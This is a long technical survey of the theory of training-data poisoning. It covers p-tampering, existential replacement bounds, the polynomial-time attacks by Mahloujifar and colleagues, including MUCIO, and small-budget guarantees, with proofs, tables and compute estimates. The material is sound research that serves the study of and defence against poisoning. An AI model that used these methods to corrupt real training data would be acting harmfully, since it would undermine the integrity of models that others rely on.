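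The adversary chooses b of the m providers before training starts. The data of a corrupted provider must stay close to its honest data, in the sense that each contribution's distribution lies within total variation distance p of the honest one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so p = 1 means full control. The attack raises the probability of the outcome from μ to at least

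μ^(1 − pb/m),

apart from an arbitrarily small loss if it has to run in polynomial time. An adversary with full control of half the providers can turn a 1 in 100 chance into 1 in 10.

On a corrupted provider's turn, the adversary simulates the rest of the training process with honest data. If the simulation ends in the desired outcome, the provider submits the first simulated contribution. Otherwise, the adversary simulates again.

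This multiplies the probability of each possible contribution by g′/g, the factor by which that contribution improves the chance of success. If the adversary controlled everything, these factors would multiply to 1/μ for every run that ends in the desired outcome. Suppose instead that it controls a random subset that includes each contribution with probability q = pb/m. The probability of a successful run is then multiplied by the product of the factors in the subset. Averaged over subsets, this product is at least its geometric mean, which is the product of all the factors raised to the power q, or (1/μ)^q. The total probability of success, averaged over the possible choices of providers, is therefore at least μ · (1/μ)^q = μ^(1−q). At least one choice must match or exceed this average, and the adversary picks that one.

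Ben-Or and Linial had already proved the same bound for joint coin tossing with fully corrupted parties, using a more complicated induction. The shorter proof also covers p-tampering, with q = p, and improves the earlier guarantee for it. An adversary who controls a random tenth of the examples can raise a probability of 1 per cent to at least 1.6 per cent, whereas the earlier guarantee was 1.1 per cent.

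In federated learning, providers keep their records private and send updates to a shared model. The attack still works because the adversary can simulate the rest of the run after seeing only the current model. The simulation also requires samples from the honest providers' distributions, which is a strong assumption. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend it by comparison with cryptography, where security is defined against an adversary who has any information that might leak. In federated learning, an adversary could gather statistics about the other providers over time.

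### The theorem of 2018

In 2018 Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody let the adversary see the whole training set and choose which examples to replace. Take a deterministic learner L, a labelling rule c and a test point x, and let μ > 0 be the probability that L errs on x after honest training on n examples. By their theorem, for every γ between 0 and 1 there is an attacker who replaces at most

k = √(n ln(1/(μγ)))

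examples, all with correctly labelled ones, and makes L err on x with probability at least 1 − γ. The same budget works against confidence. If honest training produces a risk above ε with probability μ, the attack leaves L a confidence of at most γ at that ε.

The proof applies Talagrand's inequality to sequences of n unlabelled descriptions (x₁, …, xₙ). Mahloujifar and colleagues leave the labels out of the space because the nearest member of the target set might otherwise contain mislabelled examples. Since c determines every label, each sequence still determines a training set. Let T be the set of sequences that, once labelled by c, lead L to err on x. The descriptions are drawn independently, so T is a set of probability μ in a product space. With the budget above, the inequality guarantees that a random sequence lies in Tₖ with probability at least 1 − γ.

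Whenever some member of T differs from the honest sequence in at most k positions, the attacker picks such a member, labels it with c and gives it to the learner, which then errs on x. The attacker can also avoid descriptions that D never produces, because removing them from T does not change μ.

For confidence, T contains the sequences after which the trained classifier's risk exceeds ε, and the rest of the argument is the same. Here the proof in the 2018 paper twice uses the probability of the opposite event. It equates the original confidence with Pr[T] instead of 1 − Pr[T], and the confidence under attack with the probability that the attack succeeds, which is at least 1 − γ. The confidence under attack is actually the probability that the attack fails, which is at most γ, as the theorem states.

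An attacker with no fixed cap on replacements can always succeed by moving the training set to the nearest member of T. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the mean distance to T, so this takes at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2) replacements on average, though some honest samples may need many more.

The table shows the capped budget for μ = γ = 0.01, rounded up. The last column gives the success rate that the bound μ^(1−p) guarantees an adversary who controls the same fraction of the data at random positions.

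| Examples n | Budget k | Corrupted fraction η | Success with chosen positions, at least | Success with random positions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 31% | 99% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% | 99% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 304 | 3.0% | 99% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 960 | 0.96% | 99% | 1.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.30% | 99% | 1.01% |

The learner that copies its first example shows why choosing the positions matters so much. An adversary who can choose needs to replace only that example, while one who controls a random 0.3 per cent of the data nearly always misses it.

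In practice μ usually falls as n grows, but this helps the learner only a little. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that standard PAC arguments guarantee only that the error shrinks like a power of 1/n. If μ = 1/n, a budget of 372 gives 99 per cent success at n = 10,000 and a budget of 4,292 is enough at n = 1,000,000, so the corrupted fraction still falls, from 3.7 to 0.43 per cent. Some learners have a failure probability that is exponentially small in n, and for them the fall in μ helps much more.

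The attack on confidence can succeed while raising the risk only slightly. Suppose H has a small VC dimension and contains the true rule, and the learner returns a classifier that fits every training example. If the adversary replaces 3,035 of a million examples with other correctly labelled ones, the classifier still fits all the honest examples that remain. Among the original examples, it can err only on those the adversary removed, so its risk is at most about 0.3 per cent unless the honest sample was badly unrepresentative. The attack can therefore destroy the learner's confidence for ε = 0.1 per cent, for example, but not for ε = 1 per cent. The theorem allows for this through μ, since honest training on so much data almost never produces a risk above 1 per cent. No such cap applies to a single test point, which the classifier gets either right or wrong.

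### Determinism, knowledge and computing power

The theorem requires a deterministic learner. A learner that ignores its data and labels x by tossing a coin errs half the time, however the training set is changed. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the proof still applies to any event defined on the training data themselves. One such event is that the learner errs on x with probability at least 0.9 over its own coin tosses. An attacker can make this event nearly certain if its initial probability is reasonable, but that probability is zero for the coin-tossing learner.

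The p-tampering theorem addresses the same difficulty with a bound that depends on variance. Let μ and ν be the mean and variance, over honest training sets, of the learner's probability of erring on x. The attack raises the mean by at least pν/(1 − p + pμ). This bound is zero if the learner is equally likely to err on x whichever training set it receives. For a deterministic learner, ν = μ(1 − μ), and the bound reduces to the one for yes/no outcomes.

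Randomness protects the learner only while the attacker doesn't know the random numbers. If the learner takes them from a public source that the attacker can read before acting, training is deterministic from the attacker's point of view. The theorem then applies to each random seed separately, with that seed's value of μ.

The attacker must also know the entire training set before it makes its first replacement. It needs to know the distribution D to attack confidence, because the risk depends on D, but not to attack a single test point, where D matters only through the value of μ. Many real adversaries know less. For a hospital that supplies a tenth of the records and sees only what the others have submitted so far, the multi-party result guarantees only that a probability of 1 per cent can be raised to 1.6 per cent.

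The least realistic assumption is that the attacker has unlimited computing power. The proof shows that a suitable training set exists within k replacements but gives no way to find it except search. With n = 10,000 and k = 304, there are roughly 10⁵⁹⁰ ways just to choose which examples to replace, and for each one the attacker would have to try substitutes and retrain the model. The proof therefore left open the possibility that poisoning was infeasible in practice, which polynomial-time attacks soon ruled out.

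### The objection from robust statistics

Statisticians have long had estimators that tolerate corrupted data. In 2016, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues and, separately, Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala gave efficient methods for high-dimensional data whose error depends on the corrupted fraction but not on the dimension. Such methods seem to rule out an attack that defeats every learner by corrupting a vanishing fraction of the data.

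Mahloujifar and colleagues reply that the two kinds of result don't contradict each other, because a universal attack only amplifies an existing chance of failure. They concede that attacks designed against a particular defence can achieve more, but a universal attack applies to every algorithm together with its built-in defences. The theorem treats a filter that removes suspicious examples before training, for instance, as part of the learner L. The filter can protect a test point only by lowering μ, since the theorem assumes nothing else about L.

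Robust methods bound the size of an error, such as the distance between an estimate and the true value, while the attack changes the probability of a yes/no outcome. An estimator's error can therefore stay within its bound even when the attack changes that probability.

Suppose a hospital estimates typical blood pressure by taking the median of a million readings, which follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The median's standard error is about 0.0125 mmHg. Because the median is a robust estimator, an adversary who replaces 2,330 readings, or 0.23 per cent, can shift it by less than 0.06 mmHg, which is too little to matter to a doctor.

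But suppose a rule triggers some action whenever the estimate is more than 0.029 mmHg above the true value. With unaltered data, this happens about 1 per cent of the time. The same 2,330 replacements raise the probability to 99 per cent, and each new reading can be any ordinary value somewhat above the median.

If the threshold is 0.5 mmHg above the true value, using the median protects the hospital well. The median of honest data exceeds the threshold with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, and the adversary has to replace about 20,000 readings, or 2 per cent of the data, to have an even chance of triggering the action.

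## Computing the attack in polynomial time, 2018 to 2019

When the learner is a median, the adversary can swap low readings for higher ones. With most learners, though, nobody can tell by inspection which examples to change. The 2018 theorem guarantees that a suitable training set usually exists nearby, but it provides no way to find it other than brute force.

An attacker with unlimited time could break most ciphers in use by trying every key, but cryptographers accept this because the search would take far too long. In 2018 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked whether learners could be safe in the same way, with bad training sets close by that no polynomial-time attacker can find. Computational hardness was already known to limit defenders. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had shown that finding a classifier that withstands small changes to its test inputs can be infeasible for a broad family of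 algorithms, even when the data contain enough information to identify one. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found that hardness gives learners no general protection against attackers, at least when the unwanted outcome is not too rare to begin with.

### Searching near the honest training set

In a query, the adversary trains the learner on some training set and checks whether the outcome it wants occurs, that is, whether the training set lies in the target set T. Etesami and colleagues showed in 2019 that the obvious attack, querying random training sets within the budget until one works, fails even against a majority vote.

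Let T be the set of sequences of n = 1,000,000 fair bits with at most 500,000 ones, and suppose the honest sequence has 500,500 ones, which is one standard deviation above the mean. Changing any 500 ones to zeros would put the sequence in T. But an adversary who flips 3,035 positions at random turns nearly as many zeros into ones as ones into zeros. The number of ones falls by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 55, so the probability that it falls by at least 500 is about 10⁻¹⁹.

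An adversary who knows that the learner counts ones would flip only ones. To remove this advantage, Etesami and colleagues write the bits as +1 and −1 and give each position a hidden sign, chosen by a fair coin. T is now the half-space of sequences whose signed sum is zero or less. Suppose the adversary chooses all its queries before it sees any answers. The queries then do not depend on the signs, so the effect of each query on the signed sum is a sum of independent fair coin tosses. If a query changes at most n^(1−c) positions, for some fixed c > 0, the probability that this effect reaches the order of √n is exponentially small in a power of n. But close to half of all honest sequences start that far outside T. For most choices of the signs, a polynomial number of queries therefore fails on nearly all of these sequences, so the adversary fails against at least one fixed half-space.

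Since μ is one half here, doing nothing already succeeds half the time, and no attack of this restricted kind can do noticeably better.

An adversary that queries only training sets within its budget gains nothing by adapting its queries to earlier answers. It can stop at the first "yes", so it could have chosen all its queries in advance by assuming that every answer would be "no". An efficient general attack therefore has to query training sets that differ from the honest one in far more places than its budget allows.

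### Training as a coin toss

Work on Ben-Or and Linial's coin-tossing problem produced a way to use such distant queries. In this problem, n parties send one message each, in turn, and a fixed rule converts the messages into a single bit. Poisoning fits this setting if the i-th message is the i-th training example, which an honest party draws from D, and the final bit is 1 if the training set lies in T. An online attacker who wants the learner to err is then an adversary who corrupts parties to force a 1.

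Kalai and colleagues proved in 2018 that about √n corruptions, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bias any protocol in which each party sends a single message of any length, so majority is nearly optimal among these protocols. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks had proved this for one-bit messages in 1989, and Goldwasser, Tauman Kalai and Park had proved it for symmetric protocols in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015).

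Mahloujifar and Mahmoody could not simply reuse the attack for long messages, because it goes through the tree of all possible message sequences, which takes exponential time. The adversary in that attack also has to corrupt a party before seeing the party's message, like the adaptive attacker of the earlier sections. Such an adversary can always push the bit in one direction or the other, but it can't always choose which.

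For example, suppose that one patient in 10,000 has a rare disease, and that the learner recognises it in patient x only if at least one of its 10,000 training examples has it. With honest training, the learner misses the disease with probability 37 per cent. An adaptive attacker who wants it missed must choose which examples to replace without seeing them, and 304 replacements raise the probability only to 38 per cent. If the attacker wanted the disease recognised, inserting one suitable example would be enough. A replacing attacker can swap out every example with the disease, which takes only one replacement on average and always succeeds.

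Mahloujifar and Mahmoody therefore let their adversary see each message before deciding whether to corrupt its sender. Goldwasser and colleagues had introduced this model as "strong" adaptive corruption, but their attack took exponential time and worked only on one-round protocols.

### The running probability of success

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody took a simpler argument from Kalai and colleagues, originally a new proof of the 1989 result for one-bit messages. The argument tracks g, the running probability of success from the analysis of p-tampering, as g moves from μ at the start to 0 or 1 at the end.

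Without an attack, the average of g after the next example equals its present value. Probabilists call a sequence with this property a martingale, and one built from conditional averages, like this one, is a Doob martingale, after Joseph Doob. In the example of 1,001 yes/no records, suppose that 500 of the first 1,000 are "yes" and the adversary wants the majority to be "no". The last record decides the majority and is "no" with probability 0.48, so g is 0.48. After that record, g will be 1 with probability 0.48 and 0 otherwise, which averages to its present value of 0.48.

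As in p-tampering, the adversary can estimate g by completing the training set many times with fresh draws from D, training a model on each completed set, and counting how often the model shows the outcome. These runs are the distant queries that the lower bound requires, because early in the attack a completed training set has almost nothing in common with the honest one.

### Fixed thresholds

The attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody goes through the training set once, from the first example to the last, with a threshold λ that the adversary sets beforehand. Assume for now that it can calculate g exactly. At each example it applies these rules:

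1. If some possible example would raise g by at least λ, insert the one that raises it most, whatever the honest example is.
2. Otherwise, if the honest example would lower g by λ or more, replace it with the best available one.
3. Otherwise, keep the honest example.

Rule 2 always has a suitable substitute, because the average change in g is zero and so at least one possible example does not lower it. The one-bit attack of Kalai and colleagues needs no such rule, because a fair bit that can lower g by some amount can also raise it by the same amount, so rule 1 covers both cases. With richer examples, a large possible drop in g need not come with an equally large possible rise. In the rare disease case, no example raises g by more than 0.0001, so with a λ of about 0.001 rule 1 never applies. But a patient with the disease would lower g to zero, so rule 2 replaces every such example.

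To fail, the attack has to end with g = 0, and so g must lose the whole of its initial value μ. Replacements never lower g, which leaves only the kept examples to cause the loss. Each of these changes g by less than λ in either direction. Their average effect is never negative, because the changes average zero before rule 2 removes the worst of them. Azuma's inequality, which has the same proof as McDiarmid's, covers sums of this kind: the probability that n such steps add up to −μ or less is at most

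e^(−μ²/(2nλ²)).

Setting this equal to the failure probability γ gives λ = μ/√(2n ln(1/γ)).

The number of replacements follows from how much g can rise. Under rule 1 a replacement raises g by at least λ. Under rule 2 it leaves g at least λ higher than the honest example would have. The average increase in g at each step is therefore at least λ times the probability of a replacement, and the total increase can't exceed 1 − μ. The average number of replacements is then at most (1 − μ)/λ, which is

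((1 − μ)/μ) · √(2n ln(1/γ)).

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody state the bound as (2/μ)√(n ln(2/γ)) because they have to allow for errors in estimating g. For a fixed μ, both expressions grow like √n. A polynomial-time attacker can therefore do what only a computationally unlimited one was known to do before. The attack works online, uses correctly labelled examples, and doesn't require knowing the rest of the training set.

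The factor 1/μ makes the bound weak when μ is small. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, the first formula gives 304 replacements for μ = 0.5, about 2,700 for μ = 0.1, and about 30,000 for μ = 0.01, which is three times the number of examples. In general the bound exceeds n, and is therefore useless, once μ falls below about √(2 ln(1/γ)/n). For the same γ, this threshold is 3 per cent with 10,000 examples and 0.3 per cent with a million.

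This excludes cases such as μ = 1/n, which the 2018 theorem covers. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody left open how small μ can be for a polynomial-time attack.

### Proportional thresholds

In 2019 Etesami and colleagues closed this gap with an algorithm called MUCIO, short for "MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer". It uses the same three rules but measures changes in g as ratios:

1. If some possible example would multiply g by at least e^λ, insert the best one.
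2. Otherwise, if the honest example would multiply g by e^(−λ) or less, replace it with the best one.
3. Otherwise, keep the honest example.

With exact values of g, this attack never fails. Keeping an example can lower g by a small percentage but can't make it zero, and replacing one never lowers it. Since g is either 0 or 1 at the end, it must be 1.

A majority vote shows how the two attacks use their budgets. Take 10,000 fair bits and a target set with μ = 0.01, defined by a threshold on the vote count. At the start, one extra vote raises g by about 0.00027. The additive attacker's fixed threshold has to be as low as 0.000033, because a loss of only 0.01 would ruin the attack, so it starts intervening at once. It uses the same threshold even after g has reached one half, when a loss of 0.01 would matter much less and a single vote raises g by at least 0.004. MUCIO's threshold is about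 3 per cent of g, so it doesn't intervene on the first votes, which raise g by only 2.7 per cent. When g is one half, it intervenes only if a vote would raise g by at least 0.015, which can't happen until fewer than about 700 votes remain.

To count MUCIO's replacements, Etesami and colleagues track ln(1/g), which starts at ln(1/μ) and ends at 0. They show that at each step it falls, on average, by at least

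λ · Pr[replacement] − λ²/2.

If rule 1 applies, the bound for one step is immediate, since g grows by a factor of at least e^λ. Otherwise, let t be the factor by which the honest example would multiply g, or e^(−λ) if that is larger. The average of t is at least 1, because the honest factor averages exactly 1 and t is never smaller than that factor. Since ln t lies between −λ and λ, Hoeffding's lemma shows that the average of t is at most e^(λ²/2) times the exponential of the average of ln t, so the average of ln t is at least −λ²/2. When rule 2 applies, ln t is −λ, but the substitute leaves g at least where it was, so the actual change in ln g is at least λ more than ln t. Combined with the lower bound on the average of ln t, this gives the bound for one step.

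Adding up all n steps gives

λ · E[replacements] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

Dividing by λ shows that the average number of replacements is at most ln(1/μ)/λ + nλ/2. A low threshold makes the first term large, because small gains also trigger replacements. A high threshold makes the second term large, because kept examples can then do more damage that the attacker must repair. The sum is smallest at λ = √(2 ln(1/μ)/n), where the bound becomes

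E[replacements] ≤ √(2n ln(1/μ)).

The bound now depends on the initial probability through the square root of a logarithm, as in the inequalities of McDiarmid and Talagrand. For n = 10,000 and μ = 0.01 it is 304 replacements, exactly twice the bound of 152 on the average number an unlimited attacker needs. The table gives the bounds on the average number of replacements for n = 10,000, with γ = 0.01 for the fixed threshold. The other two attacks always succeed, although for MUCIO this assumes exact knowledge of g.

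| Initial probability μ | Unlimited attacker | MUCIO | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 118 | 304 |
| 0.1 | 108 | 215 | 2,732 |
| 0.01 | 152 | 304 | more than 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 186 | 372 | more than 10,000 |

All of these numbers are upper bounds, so the attacks on a particular learner may not differ by the factor of two between the second and third columns. The unlimited attacker also sees the whole training set before changing any of it, whereas MUCIO changes or keeps each example without access to the next.

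For an adversary with a hard cap on its budget, Etesami and colleagues show by induction on n that the probability of needing k or more replacements is at most e^(nλ² − kλ)/μ. With λ = k/(2n) this becomes e^(−k²/(4n))/μ, and setting it equal to γ gives

k = 2√(n ln(1/(μγ))).

Again this is twice the existential budget, in this case Talagrand's. With μ = γ = 0.01 it comes to 607 replacements among 10,000 examples, or about 6,070 among a million. (In the paper's final choice of parameters, k contains the product of two logarithms instead of their sum, which makes it larger than the tail bound requires.)

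### Giving up when g is too small to measure

So far the attacker has known g exactly, but in practice it has to estimate g from repeated training runs. Estimating the ratio by which an example changes g is harder when g is small. A few hundred runs give a usable estimate if g is 0.3, but if g is one in a billion, a million runs will probably produce no successes, and the attacker can't tell whether the next example doubles g or halves it.

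Etesami and colleagues solve this with an abort rule, under which the attacker makes no further replacements once g falls below μ · e^(−τ). The rule can only reduce the number of replacements, but it can also make the attack fail, so they have to show that g rarely falls that low.

By the bound for one step, ln g falls by at most λ²/2 per example on average. With the best λ this adds up to at most ln(1/μ) over the whole training set, so drift alone can take g from μ down to μ². Random fluctuations come on top. As each kept example changes ln g by at most λ, Azuma's inequality limits them too, and the choice

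τ = ln(1/μ) + 2√(ln(2n/γ) · ln(1/μ))

keeps the probability of ever aborting at or below γ/2. For n = 10,000 and μ = γ = 0.01, the floor is about 8 × 10⁻¹². It is never lower than μ³γ/(2n), which is why the number of runs needed to estimate g remains polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/γ.

The attacker also can't examine every possible substitute, so it draws many candidates from D, estimates g for each and takes the one with the highest estimate. This may miss an extremely rare candidate with a higher g, but the analysis only requires that honest examples seldom have a higher g than the chosen one, which a large enough sample ensures. Since all candidates come from D with their true labels, the poisoned training set contains no wrong labels.

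An attack on confidence needs one more approximation, because the attacker wants the trained classifier's risk to exceed ε but can only estimate that risk from test examples. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody therefore count a risk above 0.99ε as a success.

### Unequal costs, dependent examples and Gaussian data

If replacing example i has weight aᵢ, MUCIO uses the threshold e^(λaᵢ) instead of e^λ, so a replacement with a larger weight must bring a larger gain. The total weight of the replacements is then of order √(ln(1/(μγ)) · Σaᵢ²), which matches Talagrand's weighted bound up to a constant. The weight of an example may also depend on the examples before it. The paper gives no algorithmic version of Talagrand's stronger inequality, in which the weights depend on the entire honest sequence.

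The proof also works when the training examples depend on one another, provided that later examples depend on the replacements. If the training set consists of n copies of a single coin toss, an online attacker can change the first toss before it is copied, and the copies will all have the new value. In a coin-tossing protocol, a polynomial-time adversary can corrupt about √n of the n parties, up to logarithmic factors, and force almost any outcome whose probability under honest play is at least a power of 1/n, even when each message depends on earlier ones.

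The same algorithm also attacks trained models, by changing a few of the n features of a test input instead of a few of n training examples. For test inputs, distances other than the number of changed features are also of interest. Etesami and colleagues cover data with n independent normal coordinates and measure distance by the sum of the absolute changes. They represent each coordinate by n fair bits whose number of ones is approximately normal, run the attack on the resulting n² bits, and convert the result back to normal coordinates. The total change is of order √(n ln(1/(μγ))). For Euclidean distance, their method guarantees only a distance of order n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, while the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that order √ln(1/(μγ)) is enough for any n.

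### The price in retrainings

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the size of its input, measured here by n, 1/μ, 1/γ and the length of an example. For the additive attack, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give a bound of order n¹²/(μγ)⁵ times the length of an example. Doubling the number of examples multiplies n¹² by about 4,000, while it multiplies the number of ways to choose the positions in a brute-force search by more than 10³⁰⁰. Even so, n¹² alone is 10⁴⁸ when n = 10,000.

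The proof of such a bound doesn't try to make it tight, so a rough calculation gives a better idea of how much computation MUCIO would need. With n = 10,000 and μ = 0.01, the attacker needs to detect changes of 3 per cent in g. At g = 0.01, it takes about 107,000 training runs just to bring the standard error of the estimate down to 3 per cent. In general the number of runs is of order n/g, and since drift can lower g to μ², an attacker should plan for about n/μ² runs per estimate, which is 10⁸ here. It needs a new estimate at each of the n steps, which makes 10¹² retrainings in total.

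If one retraining takes a second, this is 32,000 years of computing. A million machines could share the runs within each step and finish in 12 days. This estimate excludes the search for good substitutes, which requires an estimate for every candidate. With 1,000 candidates per step, the million machines would need 32 years. The parameters in the proof require about 7 × 10³³ candidates per step.

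Exploiting a common error takes far fewer training runs. With μ = 0.5, the same formula gives 40,000 runs per estimate and 4 × 10⁸ in total. If a simple model trains in a millisecond, one machine could do this in under five days, again not counting the search for candidates. For a model that takes weeks to train, even a single estimate of g is infeasible.

These computing requirements apply to an attack that treats the learner as a black box. An adversary who knows how the learner works may be able to calculate or approximate g without any training. Against the majority vote, g is a simple binomial probability and the whole attack takes a fraction of a second. A designer who relies on the computation needed for retraining to prevent an attack is therefore assuming that the attacker will find no such shortcut for that learner.

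The polynomial bound rules out a general defence of the kind cryptographers use, in which the attacker's work grows faster than any power of n while the learner's does not. No deterministic polynomial-time learner has such a defence against a budget of order √(n ln n) if the unwanted outcome's probability under honest data, μ, is at least some fixed power of 1/n. Computational hardness may still help the learner when the outcome is rarer. With n = 10,000 and μ = 10⁻¹², an attacker with unlimited computation needs at most 372 replacements on average, but one restricted to queries would have to train about 10¹² models on honest data to expect to see the outcome once.

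## Small budgets and the exact optimum for binary data, 1989 to 2021

None of the attacks described so far has a useful guarantee for an adversary who can replace only 10 of 10,000 training examples. For an outcome that has a 50 per cent chance without an attack (μ = 0.5), MUCIO's capped bound doesn't exceed 50 per cent until the budget reaches 236. Etesami and colleagues attribute this to the proofs, which first show that an attack with an unlimited budget nearly always succeeds, and then that this attack rarely needs more than a few multiples of √n replacements. Neither step gives any information about the chance of success when the attack has to stop after 10 replacements.

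Changing ten examples gains an attacker eight percentage points against a majority vote, so no attack that works against every learner can guarantee a larger gain with ten changes. Until 2021, it was unclear whether an attacker who replaces examples can achieve a gain of that order against every learner.

### The controller and the jumps

Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks (1989), in *Some Extremal Problems Arising from Discrete Control Processes*, studied an adaptive attacker who can control a small number of fair bits. In their model, a process tosses n fair coins and succeeds if the resulting sequence belongs to a given set. A controller may choose the next bit up to k times, but must do so before the coin is tossed. Their interest came partly from work on imperfect sources of randomness in computer algorithms.

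Let B(n, t) be the probability that n fair bits contain at least t ones. If the set has initial probability at least B(n, t), the controller can raise it to at least B(n − k, t − k). No better guarantee is possible, because if the set is all strings with at least t ones, the controller can only set k bits to 1 and still needs t − k ones among the rest. For n = 10,001 and k = 10, a probability of 50 per cent rises to 54 per cent. A replacing attacker gains twice as much because it doesn't use any changes on bits that are already ones.

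The earliest result on small budgets for messages of any length is in an unpublished 1993 manuscript by Richard Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo, and it concerns the jumps in g, the running probability of success. Since g is a martingale that ends at 0 or 1, its squared jumps add up to μ(1 − μ) on average. For μ = 0.5, the average squared jump is 1/(4n), which corresponds to a jump of 0.005 when n = 10,000. Cleve and Impagliazzo proved that, with at least some constant probability, a run contains a jump of order 1/√n or more, so this average never comes entirely from rare, enormous jumps.

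An attacker who can replace examples can use a jump in either direction. If the honest example would lower g by 0.005, the attacker discards it and draws another from D, which on average leaves g unchanged and so avoids the 0.005 drop. If some possible example would raise g by 0.005, the attacker can insert it. Cleve and Impagliazzo used the jumps only for untargeted attacks, in which the attacker does not choose the direction. Etesami and colleagues later made the attack targeted. If an attacker can spot a jump of size α with probability ρ, one replacement raises the probability of its chosen outcome by at least αρ/4.

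*Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing* (Khorasgani, Maji and Mukherjee, 2019) gives a more elementary argument with explicit constants. For every μ, there is a rule for stopping the process at a jump whose average size is at least 2μ(1 − μ)/√(2n − 1), which is 0.0035 for μ = 0.5 and n = 10,000.

### Why the attacker must see the example first

Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, describe a protocol that an adaptive attacker can hardly influence in one direction. Each of n parties sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise. The outcome is the AND of the messages, so it is 1 only if every party sends 1. If all parties are honest, the outcome is 1 with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37.

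The rare disease example has the same structure, with a 0 for each patient who has the disease. Even if an adaptive attacker who wants a 1 corrupts half the parties, the attack succeeds only if none of the other half sends a 0. This happens with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n/2), or about 0.61.

A replacing attacker waits for a 0 and changes it to a 1. The number of zeros is close to a Poisson variable with mean 1, so one replacement is enough with probability 0.74, two with probability 0.92 and three with probability 0.98. For n = 10,000, three replacements therefore achieve far more than 5,000 adaptive corruptions do.

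Against the AND protocol, an adaptive attacker gains only about 0.37k/n from k corruptions when k is small, so no theorem can guarantee such an attacker a gain of order k/√n towards an outcome of its choice.

### One replacement

In 2021 Etesami and colleagues proved that a replacing attacker does have such a guarantee. They started from the additive attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, with its fixed threshold λ, and merged its two reasons for replacing an example into one rule. For each honest example, the attacker compares the value of g after that example with the highest value any possible example would give. If the difference exceeds λ, the attacker replaces the honest example with the best one, and otherwise keeps it. The attacker stops replacing examples once it has used up its budget.

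For the analysis, suppose first that the budget is unlimited. After each step, g lies within λ of the highest value it could have reached at that step, so its possible values span an interval of length λ. Its average change is never negative. By Azuma's inequality, the attack then fails with probability at most

err = e^(−2μ²/(nλ²)).

The exponent is four times that of the original attack, so the threshold can be twice as high for the same risk of failure. This also helps adversaries with large budgets. For n = 10,000, μ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the bound on the average number of replacements falls from 304 to 152.

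An attacker limited to one replacement behaves exactly like the unlimited attacker until it makes that replacement. The unlimited attacker succeeds with probability at least 1 − err. A run without replacements is an honest run, and honest runs end in the target set with probability μ, so the attacker succeeds without a replacement with probability at most μ. The probability p₁ that it makes a replacement is therefore at least 1 − err − μ.

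Each replacement raises g by at least λ compared with keeping the honest example, so the probability of success with one replacement satisfies

μ₁ ≥ μ + λp₁ ≥ μ + λ(1 − err − μ).

Setting λ = μ/√n makes err equal to e⁻², or about 0.135. For n = 10,000 and μ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.005, the attacker makes its replacement with probability at least 0.36, and its gain is at least 0.0018. The best possible threshold would raise this lower bound only to 0.0019. Against a majority vote, the attacker gains 0.008.

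The argument requires the additive threshold because, with MUCIO's proportional threshold, a replacement made when g is close to zero may multiply g by the required factor and still add almost nothing to the probability of success.

### From one replacement to k

Let μₖ be the attacker's probability of success with budget k, and pₖ the probability that it makes a k-th replacement. Attackers with budgets k − 1 and k act identically until the k-th replacement, which is worth at least λ. Therefore

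μₖ ≥ μₖ₋₁ + λpₖ.

If the attacker never reaches its k-th replacement, it has acted like the unlimited attacker throughout the run. Such runs can end in success with probability at most μₖ₋₁, since the attacker with budget k − 1 succeeds in all of them too. This gives pₖ ≥ 1 − err − μₖ₋₁, and the recursion becomes

μₖ ≥ μₖ₋₁ + λ(1 − err − μₖ₋₁).

In other words, each additional replacement closes at least a fraction λ of the distance between the current probability and the ceiling 1 − err. With λ = μ/√n, after k replacements

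μₖ ≥ μ + (1 − (1 − μ/√n)ᵏ) · (1 − e⁻² − μ).

For n = 10,000, μ = 0.5 and k = 10, the first factor is 0.049 and the second is 0.365, so the guaranteed gain is 0.018. The gain against a majority vote is 0.08, more than four times as much. When k is small compared with √n/μ, the guaranteed gain is of order μk/√n. This is the best possible order for any fixed μ, because no attack on a majority vote gains more than order k/√n.

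The table compares three success rates for n = 10,000 and μ = 0.5. The last column shows the highest rate any attacker can reach against a majority vote.

| Budget k | 2021 bound | MUCIO's capped bound | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | no gain | 50.8% |
| 10 | 51.8% | no gain | 57.9% |
| 50 | 58.1% | no gain | 84.1% |
| 100 | 64.4% | no gain | 97.7% |
| 300 | 78.4% | 78.9% | over 99.9% |
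| 500 | 83.5% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The 2021 bound is better than MUCIO's for budgets up to about 300. With larger budgets, it approaches its ceiling of 1 − e⁻², or 86.5 per cent, while MUCIO's approaches 100 per cent.

Against a majority vote, the attack gains more than the low figures in the second column. At the start of the count, changing a zero to a one raises g by 0.008, which is above the threshold of 0.005. The attacker therefore changes the first ten zeros it sees and gains the full 0.08. The bound is lower because it has to hold for every learner and the proof discards something at each step.

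Etesami and colleagues also describe a way past the ceiling. A process under a one-replacement attack is itself a random process with a higher probability of success, so a second one-replacement attack can act on it, using a threshold suited to that higher probability. Repeating this k times, with the best threshold at each stage, can bring the adversary's success rate as close to 100 per cent as it likes. For 100 replacements, the guarantee rises from 64 to about 67 per cent. But each attack has to simulate the earlier ones, so the running time is polynomial only if k is fixed.

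### Poisoning with few examples

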